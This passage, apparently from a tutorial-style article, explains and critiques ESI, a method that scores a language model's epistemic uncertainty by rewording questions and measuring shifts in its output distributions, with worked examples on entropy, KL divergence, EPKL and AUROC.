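# Measuring a language model's uncertainty by rewording the question and comparing its output distributions

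## Uncertainty in language models and how it is scored

A language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Those probabilities depend on the exact wording of the question. For example, "For which team did Babe Ruth blast his last Major League home run?" and "Babe Ruth hit his final Major League home run while playing for which team?" mean the same thing, and the answer to both is the Boston Braves. Yet a model might give "Boston" a probability of 0.8 and "New York" 0.2 after the first question, and 0.5 each after the second (the figures are illustrative).

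This dependence on wording makes it possible to estimate a model's uncertainty about a question by rewording it several times, without changing its meaning, and measuring how much the probabilities change. A larger change gives a higher uncertainty score. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed the fullest version of the method in *ESI* ("Epistemic uncertainty quantification via Semantic-preserving Intervention"), where the intervention is a rewording. ESI keeps the model's answer to the original question fixed and averages the change in the probabilities along that answer over a handful of rewordings. Researchers disagree about whether such a change shows missing knowledge, an ambiguous question or mere sensitivity to wording.

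A score of this kind is useful in practice because wrong answers often look just like right ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the example of a model that is 95% confident in a wrong classification, which a user may never question. If the model instead reports high uncertainty, a person can step in before anyone acts on the classification. With a language model, high uncertainty can also trigger a refusal to answer, a request for clarification or longer reasoning.

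### Token distributions and answer distributions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of the answer already written, $y_{<t}$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the token distribution, $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$. A complete answer $y$ of $N$ tokens has a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

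$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Suppose "Boston" has probability 0.8, "Braves" has probability 0.9 after "Boston", and the token that ends the answer then has probability 0.95. The answer "Boston Braves" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The answer distribution consists of the probabilities of all possible complete answers, each calculated this way.

A single forward pass gives the model's whole token distribution at a given position. Computing the whole answer distribution is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ sequences of just five tokens. One can still compute the probability of any particular answer, or sample answers from the model. A score based on output probabilities must therefore use those probabilities or samples, or use the token distributions along one answer, as ESI does.

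Long answers also get low probabilities even when nothing about them is doubtful, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. The usual remedy is to divide the answer's log probability by the number of tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this assumes long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which holds for some tasks and fails for others.

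Greedy decoding and sampling are two common ways to turn the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it yields the same answer each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs can yield different answers. Raising the temperature setting flattens the token distributions, which makes unlikely tokens more common and the answers more varied.

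### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the split of 0.8 and 0.2 between Boston and New York has an entropy of 0.50. An even split has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes, and complete certainty has an entropy of zero. The entropy of the whole answer distribution is called predictive entropy, and Kuhn and colleagues treat it as the total uncertainty of a prediction.

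The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Let $P$ be the 0.8/0.2 split after the first wording and $Q$ the even split after the second. Then $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or 0.19, while $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is 0.22. The measure is not symmetric, so one has to say which distribution comes first.

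The divergence also has no upper limit. The divergence of an even split from a distribution that gives the second outcome a probability of one in a thousand is 2.8, and it rises to 6.2 if that probability is one in a million. A few tokens with values this large can dominate an average, which is one reason the final ESI score uses a bounded distance instead.

Entropy can miss a change that KL divergence detects. Suppose the second wording had reversed the probabilities, with 0.2 for Boston and 0.8 for New York. The entropy is 0.50 under both wordings, so by that measure the model is as confident as before, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.83. In cases like this, rewording the question gives information that one wording alone would not.

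### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data itself, and training cannot remove it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin toss, whose outcome no model of any size can predict with certainty.

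In question answering, aleatoric uncertainty mostly means that several answers are acceptable. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model may have the right answer and still spread its probability over many replies, because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be phrased in several equally good ways. Li and colleagues cite the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", to which many different replies would be fine. High predictive entropy on such a question is not a sign of error, so they aim to measure epistemic uncertainty alone. A score that also includes aleatoric uncertainty will flag good answers to open questions.

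The classical way to separate the two treats the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training sets, as themselves uncertain. One imagines many versions of the model, all compatible with the training data, and splits the total entropy as follows:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions, and counts as aleatoric. The second is the mutual information between answer and parameters, which measures how much those predictions differ, and counts as epistemic. Suppose a model has two equally plausible versions. If one gives Boston a probability of 1 and the other gives New York a probability of 1, each has zero entropy, so all 0.69 nats of entropy in their averaged prediction are epistemic. If both split their probability evenly between the two cities,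 their predictions are identical, so the same 0.69 nats are aleatoric.

This calculation is rarely practical for large language models. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of 159 papers on the subject, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note that the parameters are extremely numerous and often inaccessible. ESI avoids the problem by varying the wording of the question, whereas the classical approach varies the parameters.

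Recent work also disputes how well the distinction fits language models, partly for reasons that apply to models in general. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, since the same variability can fall under either heading depending on the model and its inputs. Liang and colleagues repeat a standard example in which two classes overlap when a model has only one feature but may separate cleanly when it has a second, so uncertainty that looked irreducible was due to missing information. An ambiguous question is similar, because a follow-up question to the user could resolve it.

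Other objections are specific to language models. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed pair of numbers per output cannot capture uncertainty in a multi-turn conversation. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) replaces the pair with three sources: ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in decoding. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the traditional split too crude but says it may still be a useful conceptual foundation. The terms remain in wide use, and ESI's claim to measure specifically epistemic uncertainty depends on them.

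### Testing a score

Researchers can't observe a model's uncertainty directly, so they test an uncertainty score by how well it predicts the model's mistakes. They ask the model questions with known answers and label its greedy answer to each as right or wrong.

Free-form answers are hard to label as right or wrong because they seldom match the reference word for word. A common rule uses Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, count an answer as right when its Rouge-L score is above 0.5, while Kuhn and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3. Li and colleagues instead use BEM, a measure of similarity in meaning built for question answering, with a threshold of 0.7. In their example, a question asks for the spiciest part of a chili pepper, and the reference answer is the placenta. The model's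 answer, "Placental tissue", scores 0.812 on BEM and zero on Rouge-L.

The choice of labelling rule can change many of the labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 chat 7B's accuracy was 40% when scored with BEM and 8% when scored with Rouge-L. Results from papers with different labelling rules are therefore hard to compare, even when the test questions are the same.

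Once the answers are labelled right or wrong, the standard measure of an uncertainty score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Say two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one. Some papers, including ESI, multiply the figure by 100.

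AUROC measures only ranking. Calibration is a separate property. Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers given a confidence of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Neither property implies the other. If a model is right on 70% of a test set, giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 produces perfect calibration on that set but an AUROC of 0.5. Cubing a set of well-calibrated confidences ruins their calibration but keeps their order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

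Kuhn and colleagues prefer AUROC for free-form answers because a calibration-style measure would require the total probability of every possible way of stating the correct answer, which nobody can compute. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 of the 159 papers test their scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking measures such as AUROC. With a good ranking, a user can decide which answers to check first, but can't tell how likely any one of them is to be wrong. Choosing a cut-off for action still requires labelled examples from the task.

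### Scores that sample many answers to one wording

Most alternatives to the rewording method keep the question fixed and measure how much the model's sampled answers vary. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy because plain entropy counts differences in wording as uncertainty, even when the answers mean the same thing. For example, a model that sometimes answers "France's capital is Paris" and sometimes "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain about which city is the capital.

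The method first samples a number of answers, ten per question in the main experiments. A smaller language model then checks whether the answers in each pair entail each other, given the question, and those that do go into one cluster. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities within each cluster and computes the entropy over clusters. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, there are three clusters and the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the first two merge and the entropy drops to 0.33.

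With a 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. Much of the signal comes from the number of distinct meanings among the model's answers. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, and counting them gives an AUROC of 0.79.

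Duan and colleagues object that the usual sum of token uncertainties treats all tokens alike. In the answer "density of an object", "density" carries nearly all the meaning, but "of" can contribute as much uncertainty or more. Their method, Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), measures each token's relevance by deleting it and checking how much the meaning of the sentence changes. It scales these relevance values to sum to one and uses them to weight the tokens' negative log probabilities.

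A second weighting applies to whole answers. For each sampled answer $s_j$, SAR computes

$$E(s_j) = -\log\Big(p(s_j \mid x) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k \neq j} g(s_j, s_k)\, p(s_k \mid x)\Big)$$

where $g$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 and $t$ is a constant. The full method puts the token-weighted probabilities in place of $p$ and averages the result over the samples. An answer that resembles other probable answers thus counts as less uncertain. The effect is like that of clustering, without a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same. Duan and colleagues set $t$ to 0.001, which multiplies the similarity term by a thousand, so in practice agreement with the other samples matters far more than an answer's own probability.

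Across four instruction-tuned models and two datasets, with five samples per question, SAR averaged an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.653 for semantic entropy. The gain came from weighting whole answers, which on its own scored 0.727, slightly above the full method. Plain predictive entropy scored 0.675, also above semantic entropy, which suggests that the advantage of clustering by meaning is less certain than the earlier OPT results imply.

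Li and colleagues object that both methods estimate total uncertainty, so a question with many good answers looks like one the model cannot answer. The methods can also miss uncertainty because neither changes the wording of the question. Both give a low uncertainty score to a model that always answers "Boston" under one wording and "New York" under another.

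## Why a shift under rewording is read as uncertainty

A change in a model's probabilities after a rewording is a fact about the model's behaviour, and interpreting it as uncertainty about the answer requires a further argument. Li and colleagues begin their argument with a causal account of how people reply to text.

### The causal argument

The account begins with a speaker who has a meaning in mind and puts it into words. The choice of words also depends on things other than the meaning, such as the speaker's vocabulary, grammar, habits and biases. Li and colleagues group these into a context variable, $U_C$. The person who replies reads the text $C$, infers its meaning $S_{\text{infer}}$, works out what a suitable reply would mean, $S_R$, and puts that into words as the reply $R$:

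$$C \rightarrow S_{\text{infer}} \rightarrow S_R \rightarrow R$$

The replier's own vocabulary and habits, $U_R$, also affect the wording of the reply.

Text and reply are correlated partly through this chain of causes and partly because $U_C$ and $U_R$ are correlated. People who write to each other usually share a language and many of its conventions, which produces the second correlation. That link is not causal, because the speaker's turns of phrase don't determine which reply is correct.

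Training teaches a model to predict the next token, and both correlations help with that, so the model may learn that certain phrasings tend to come before certain replies instead of learning the causal chain. When the question is about Babe Ruth's last home run, a model that uses the chain identifies the event and retrieves the team, while a model that relies on surface patterns completes the sentence with a team that often follows similar words.

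A rewording should tell these two models apart. It changes $C$ but leaves $S_{\text{infer}}$ as it was, so nothing further down the chain changes, and a model that answers through the chain should give the same reply. A model that depended on the phrasing has lost its cue. Li and colleagues therefore propose to measure uncertainty as the expected change in the model's output over rewordings:

$$U(\mathcal{M}, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim f_I}\big[V(\tilde{x}; x, \mathcal{M})\big]$$

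Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is a rewording drawn at random by some procedure $f_I$, and $V$ is any measure of how much the output differs between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. The formula does not specify how to make the rewordings or how to measure the change.

Li and colleagues assume that a model is uncertain when it relies on surface patterns. They support this assumption with a comparison to people, who tend to be less sure of an answer when they have only clues or patterns to go on than when they understand the mechanism behind it. The comparison is loose, since people can also be very sure of things they believe by association alone.

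The claim that rewording removes the surface cue also fails when the cue appears in every rewording. Babe Ruth spent most of his career with the New York Yankees. A model that simply associates "Babe Ruth" with "Yankees" will answer "New York Yankees" however the question is worded, because every sensible rewording contains his name. This model relies on a spurious correlation in the causal account's sense, yet its output hardly changes.

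The method can also overstate uncertainty. The argument relies on the assumption that the true language-generating process gives the same reply distribution for every rewording. That is plausible for the meaning of the reply but less so for its words. A formal question tends to get a formal reply, which is one reason $U_C$ and $U_R$ are correlated. A model that predicted human replies perfectly would therefore move some probability from "Boston" to "The" or "It" as the style of the question changed, while remaining certain of the team. ESI compares token distributions, so it counts some of this movement as uncertainty.

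Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model can reach correct answers through a robust causal pathway. This assumption may fail for a small model whose correct answers, like its wrong ones, come mostly from spurious correlations. Rewording the question would then shift its correct answers as much as its wrong ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the method needs a large, well-trained model but have not tested this extensively.

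To test whether the rewordings have to keep the meaning, the researchers replaced a random word in each question with its antonym. The score became much worse at predicting errors, whereas every meaning-preserving change they tried did better than SAR, the strongest competing score. This fits the causal account, in which a change of meaning should alter even a perfect model's reply, but it doesn't show that a shift under a rewording that keeps the meaning comes from missing knowledge.

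### An argument from geometry

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a second argument, which needs no assumptions about how people produce language. It represents the truth as an unknown function $f^*$ that turns an input, a list of $d$ numbers, into a single number, and the model as an approximation, $\hat{f}$. One can partly check $\hat{f}$ without knowing $f^*$, because one often knows that certain inputs must have the same true value. For example, someone who doesn't know where Ruth finished his career can still tell that two wordings of the question ask the same thing.

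We can picture $f^*$ as the height of a landscape, where all the inputs with the same true value as $x_0$ lie on a contour line. If the model's predicted height varies along that line, the model is wrong about the landscape's shape there, and we can tell this without knowing the true height of any point.

Their Lemma 2.1 makes the picture precise for small steps. Near $x_0$ the contour is almost straight, and it runs at right angles to the gradient $\nabla f^*(x_0)$, the direction in which $f^*$ rises fastest. Song and colleagues draw a random Gaussian step with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, remove the part that lies along $\nabla f^*(x_0)$, and add the rest to $x_0$ to get a new input $x'$. For small enough $\sigma$,

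$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat{f}(x')\big] = \|\nabla \hat{f}(x_0)\|^2 \sin^2\theta + O(\sigma)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat{f}$ and $f^*$ at $x_0$. The lemma requires that $\hat{f}$ be twice differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives, and that neither gradient be zero at $x_0$. The reasoning is short. Over a small step, $\hat{f}$ changes by the step multiplied by its gradient. The steps all lie at right angles to $\nabla f^*$, so only the part of $\nabla \hat{f}$ in those directions matters, and its length is $\|\nabla \hat{f}\| \sin\theta$.

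Suppose an input has two coordinates, $a$ for meaning and $b$ for style. The true function is $f^* = a$, and the model has learned $\hat{f} = a + 0.5b$. Moving along a contour of $f^*$ changes only $b$, and $\hat{f}$ changes by half as much, so the variance divided by $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. The right-hand side is also 0.25, because the squared length of the model's gradient is 1.25 and $\sin^2\theta$ is 0.2. If the model hadn't learned to depend on style, both sides would be zero.

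Song and colleagues conclude that a larger variance implies worse alignment between the gradients and so more uncertainty. But zero variance doesn't show that a model's answers are right, because the lemma concerns slopes rather than values. A model with $\hat{f} = f^* + 100$ is wrong by 100 everywhere, yet its variance along the contour is zero. The variance is also zero for $\hat{f} = -f^*$, where the gradients point in opposite directions, because the sine of 180° is zero. More generally, the variance is zero for any model whose output depends only on the true value, however badly the model distorts that value. The variance also depends on the steepness of $\hat{f}$, so two models with the same misalignment can have quite different variances.

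The lemma also fits language models only loosely. Song and colleagues say it is too simple to model them realistically, because the models' outputs are token sequences and exact equivalents of a question are hard to sample. The lemma relies on arbitrarily small steps, which text does not have. Song and colleagues use it to motivate perturbing inputs in general, but build their score on different mathematics.

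### Distance from the truth

Both arguments so far say that instability is a bad sign, but neither defines the quantity that a score should estimate. Li and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the model's answer distribution to that of a ground-truth model with parameters $\theta^*$:

$$D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, \theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \theta^*)\big)$$

Either distribution can come first in the divergence, and *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* puts the truth first. If the truth gives Boston a probability of 0.99 and New York 0.01, while the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.43 with the model first and 0.18 with the truth first. The model-first order penalises the model mainly for giving probability to answers that the truth all but excludes, while the truth-first order penalises it for giving too little probability to answers that the truth allows.

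The order also affects what counts as aleatoric. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) put the model first and define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between model and truth. This equals the model's entropy plus the divergence above. The aleatoric part is the model's entropy, which is 0.50 in the example even though the question has a single right answer. With the truth first, the aleatoric part is the entropy of the truth, which is 0.06. They prefer to put the model first because the measure can then match whichever model makes the prediction.

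Li and colleagues add a complication of their own. A model might guess the right answer to one particular wording through a spurious correlation, which would make its divergence from the truth deceptively low. They therefore average over rewordings, on the assumption that the true distribution is the same for all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim f_I(x)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid \tilde{x}, \theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

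This slightly changes what is being measured. A model that fails on most other wordings now counts as uncertain even if it answers the user's wording correctly.

### Expected pairwise KL divergence over parameters

Nobody has access to the true distribution, so something has to stand in for it. The substitute that Li and colleagues adapt comes from work on ensembles, which are collections of models trained for the same task. Its first source is Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, who study translation and speech recognition. As in the classical approach, they treat the parameters as uncertain and give each setting a posterior probability, meaning its probability in light of the training data. They then define the expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) as the average divergence between the answer distributions of two parameter settings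 drawn at random from the posterior:

$$K(y, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_1, \theta_2}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, \theta_1) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose two versions of a model are equally plausible. One gives Boston a probability of 0.8 and New York 0.2, and the other gives each city 0.5. Two random draws pick the same version half the time, and the divergence is then zero. Otherwise it is 0.19 or 0.22, depending on the order, so the average divergence, or EPKL, is about 0.10. The mutual information between answer and parameters is 0.05 in the same example. EPKL is never smaller than this mutual information, and Malinin and Gales call the difference reverse mutual information.

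Malinin and Gales present EPKL as a measure of an ensemble's diversity. The interpretation of EPKL as a distance from the truth comes from Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*. They show that mutual information is the expected divergence of a single model from the average prediction of all plausible models, so using it means treating that average as the truth. They object that the average generally differs from the truth, and that there may be no plausible parameter setting whose predictions match the average.

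Their alternative treats every plausible setting as possibly the true one. For a given model $\theta$, they average its divergence from every candidate truth $\tilde{\theta}$, weighting each by its posterior probability. Averaging over $\theta$ as well gives EPKL. This works because, as far as the data can show, $\theta^*$ is just another draw from the posterior, so if all the plausible settings agree on an answer, the true setting must agree too.

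In image classification, the 2023 paper by Schweighofer and colleagues compares EPKL with mutual information for detecting unfamiliar images and naturally misleading ones. EPKL had the higher AUROC in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.119.

The reasoning requires that the true model be among those the chosen architecture can represent, which Schweighofer and colleagues assume explicitly. It also requires that the draws come from something close to the real posterior, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations that take little compute often differ from it substantially. When both conditions hold, theory supports estimates based on varying the parameters. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) study estimates of mutual information obtained by repeatedly refitting a classifier to randomly reweighted copies of its training data. They prove that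 the ratio of this estimate to the exact Bayesian value tends to 1 as the data grow. Their proof assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution, along with several technical conditions on smoothness and identifiability.

### Replacing parameters with rewordings

Li and colleagues keep the form of EPKL but hold the parameters fixed and draw two rewordings instead:

$$K(y, \tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_1, \tilde{x}_2}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid \tilde{x}_1, \theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid \tilde{x}_2, \theta)\big)\Big]$$

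They propose this as an approximation to the average divergence from the truth over rewordings, and justify it "by analogy" with the parameter version. The token-by-token derivation in their appendix starts from $K(y, \tilde{x})$ and shows how to compute it, but doesn't derive the step from the unknown truth to the model's own replies.

The analogy is weakest at that step. When the parameters vary, the stand-in for the truth is drawn from a distribution, shaped by training data, over what the truth might be. Rewording the question instead makes the stand-in the same model's reply to a different wording. The approximation holds only if the truth resembles the model's reply to a randomly chosen rewording, but rewording the question provides no evidence about where Babe Ruth played. The 2024 framework by Schweighofer and colleagues has a category for measures that use one fixed model as the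 stand-in for the truth, a choice they describe as simple but probably biased. ESI is an extreme case because the fixed model is also the one being examined.

The size of the gap can be worked out. Write $p_{\tilde{x}}$ for the model's answer distribution under rewording $\tilde{x}$, $\bar{p}$ for the average of these distributions over rewordings, and $p^*$ for the truth. A standard identity splits the target into two parts:

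$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[D_{KL}(p_{\tilde{x}} \,\|\, p^*)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[D_{KL}(p_{\tilde{x}} \,\|\, \bar{p})\big] + D_{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, p^*)$$

EPKL over rewordings splits in a similar way, into the counterparts of mutual information and reverse mutual information:

$$K(y, \tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[D_{KL}(p_{\tilde{x}} \,\|\, \bar{p})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[D_{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, p_{\tilde{x}})\big]$$

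Both equations have the same first term, which measures how far the model's replies scatter around their own average. The second term in the target is the distance from the average reply to the truth, while in EPKL it is the distance from the average reply to the individual replies, which is another measure of scatter.

The scatter is one part of the model's average distance from the truth, and the other part can't be negative, so the average distance is at least as large as the scatter. If the truth is the same for every rewording, a model whose output distribution changes between rewordings must be wrong under at least some of them. Invariance is therefore necessary for matching the truth, but it is not sufficient, because a model with no scatter can still be any distance from the truth.

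The table gives some illustrative figures for two equally likely wordings, when the truth gives Boston 0.99 and New York 0.01.

| Probability of Boston, first wording | Probability of Boston, second wording | EPKL over rewordings | Average divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 4.18 |

EPKL and the real divergence agree for the model that answers correctly under one wording and is confidently wrong under the other. They agree because one of its two replies is the truth, as the substitution assumes, though the match is exact only because the numbers are symmetric. For the hesitant model, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, EPKL is about a tenth of the real divergence. The last model, which confidently answers New York, is the furthest from the truth but gets the same EPKL score as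 the model that answers correctly under both wordings.

Sampling many answers to a single wording doesn't catch this last model either, since it says "New York" nearly every time. EPKL improves on entropy for open questions. If the true distribution covers many good replies and the model matches it under every wording, the divergence from the truth and the EPKL are both zero, while the entropy is high. This supports the claim that ESI ignores aleatoric uncertainty, at least for shifts in the complete answer distribution.

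A score can be useful without being close to the target in absolute terms. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it would be enough if questions with unstable replies were usually the ones that the model gets wrong. That is an empirical matter, and it may vary between models and subjects. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the term "proxy failure" for cases where a score derived from a model's behaviour stops tracking correctness. They prove a limit for any real-valued score $S$ whose values vary continuously among both right and wrong answers:

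$$\Big|\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(C, S)}{2\,p_c(1 - p_c)}}$$

Here $C$ is whether the answer is correct (not the text $C$ of the causal account), $p_c$ is the share of correct answers, and $I(C, S)$ is the mutual information between correctness and score. If half the answers are correct and the mutual information is 0.01, the AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. The bound applies to both ESI and entropy. If a model's wrong answers were as stable under rewording as its right ones, the shift would carry no information about correctness, and rescaling the score could not add any.

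Srey and colleagues tested ten scores that don't involve rewording the question and found large differences between datasets. With Qwen-3-4B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA but only 0.34 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. This is a reason not to assume that a score that works on one set of questions will work on another, though it doesn't show that scores based on rewording fail in the same way.

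### Whether knowledge requires invariance

A stable answer can be wrong, but it is less clear whether an unstable answer shows that the model lacks the knowledge, partly because that depends on what "knowing" means. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They checked the rewordings for equivalence and used deterministic decoding, so random sampling could not explain the differences. For up to 23% of questions, the label for the original wording (such as correct or incorrect) differed from the majority label across the wordings. Up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting labels.

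Most of this didn't show up in overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wordings and 52.7% by majority vote over the rewordings, yet the label changed for 16% of the questions, and 31% of the sets contained a conflict.

Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answer a question correctly under at least one wording but fail under others. They take this as evidence that the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it consistently. They distinguish a model's maximum capability, the share of questions it answers correctly under at least one wording, from its reliable capability, the share it answers correctly under all of them. Adding wordings can inflate maximum capability, because each one is another chance for a lucky guess.

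In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) use a lenient standard for multiple-choice tests, crediting a model with knowing a fact if at least one reasonable phrasing of the answer gets a high probability. They say that averaging over phrasings would measure robustness instead.

ESI's target is such an average, so it is closer to the strict standard. By the lenient standard, a large shift may mean only that the model has the answer but doesn't always produce it. A user has reason to check the reply whether the fact is missing or just not produced reliably. More training data would help with a missing fact, while rewording the question might be enough to get one the model already has.

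In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) define a model's confidence as the probability that a given answer is correct, and they attach it to a whole class of equivalent prompts, so it can't depend on phrasing. This avoids the question of what knowledge is. They appeal to the Dutch book argument from probability theory, which treats confidence as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is correct. Suppose a model's confidence in Boston is 0.80 under one wording and 0.50 under another. A trader could buy the contract from the model at 50 cents, sell it back at 80 cents, and make 30 cents whether or not Boston is correct.

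This argument supports invariance without the causal account, but it shows only that two different confidences can't both be the model's coherent belief about one fact. It doesn't show which is right, or that a larger difference means a less reliable answer. Matta and colleagues also point out that when measured confidences are incoherent, the fault may lie in the model's beliefs or in the method that estimates them.

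Their measurements illustrate the second possibility. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Over 1,500 facts with two phrasings each, the confidence differed by an average of 0.163 between phrasings. Some of this difference must be sampling noise. If the model's real confidence were 0.5 under both phrasings, two independent estimates from 16 samples would still differ by about 0.14 on average. ESI doesn't have this problem because it compares the model's probabilities directly.

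Two other estimators in the same study changed far less with the phrasing. One is the confidence the model states when asked, and the other is the probability it assigns to "true" when asked to verify its answer. Both indicate near-certainty for almost every answer, so rewording can change them very little, and Matta and colleagues call their consistency vacuous. On a set of hard factual questions, they had AUROCs of 0.559 and 0.596, while the sampled confidence, which was the most sensitive to phrasing, reached 0.825.

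## Making rewordings that keep the meaning

The argument for ESI works only if the rewordings keep the question's meaning. Li and colleagues reword a question either by having a second language model paraphrase it or by deleting single letters from some of its words.

### Paraphrases from a second model

Li and colleagues prompt DeepSeek-V2.5, a large language model, to write several distinct paraphrases of a question. The prompt includes two worked examples with seven paraphrases each. In one example, the question is who played George Washington in a television series about John Adams, and one paraphrase is "In the John Adams series, who portrayed George Washington?" ESI uses five paraphrases per question.

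The paraphrases in the other example, which asks for the dates of the Manhattan Project, are fairly loose. One is a sentence to complete ("The manhattan project began and ended in ?"), and another starts with "Can you tell me when". A model that is certain of the dates might start its reply to the first with a year and its reply to the second with "Yes", and ESI would count that difference as uncertainty.

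DeepSeek-V2.5 doesn't always produce enough distinct paraphrases. In their repeated experiments, Li and colleagues sample from a pool of at least ten per question, and when there are fewer than ten paraphrases, they add versions of the question with letters deleted. Some of the paraphrasing results therefore depend partly on letter deletion.

### Skip-One-Char

The second method, Skip-One-Char, is much cheaper because it needs no second model. It goes through the question word by word and selects each word with probability $p = 0.3$. From a selected word of $M_n$ characters it deletes the character at position

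$$k \sim \text{Uniform}(M^*, M_n)$$

with $M^* = 3$, so every position from the third to the last is equally likely. Words of one or two characters stay as they are. The first two letters always survive, which helps to keep the word recognisable.

In the question "For which team did Babe Ruth blast his last Major League home run?", all 13 words have at least three letters, so any of them can lose one, and on average 3.9 do. A possible result is "For which tem did Babe Ruth blas his last Major Leage hom run?" ESI uses ten such versions per question.

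A person would read a question with a misspelled word as the same question, but the change is larger for a language model because a misspelling can alter how the text divides into tokens. "League" may be a single token, for example, while "Leage" may need two or three. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a plausible reason why small typos lower models' accuracy on tests, since the different tokens affect the rest of the computation.

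The rule also applies to names and numbers. It can turn "team" into "tea" and "1927" into "192", and the second change could make a different answer correct.

### What stays fixed

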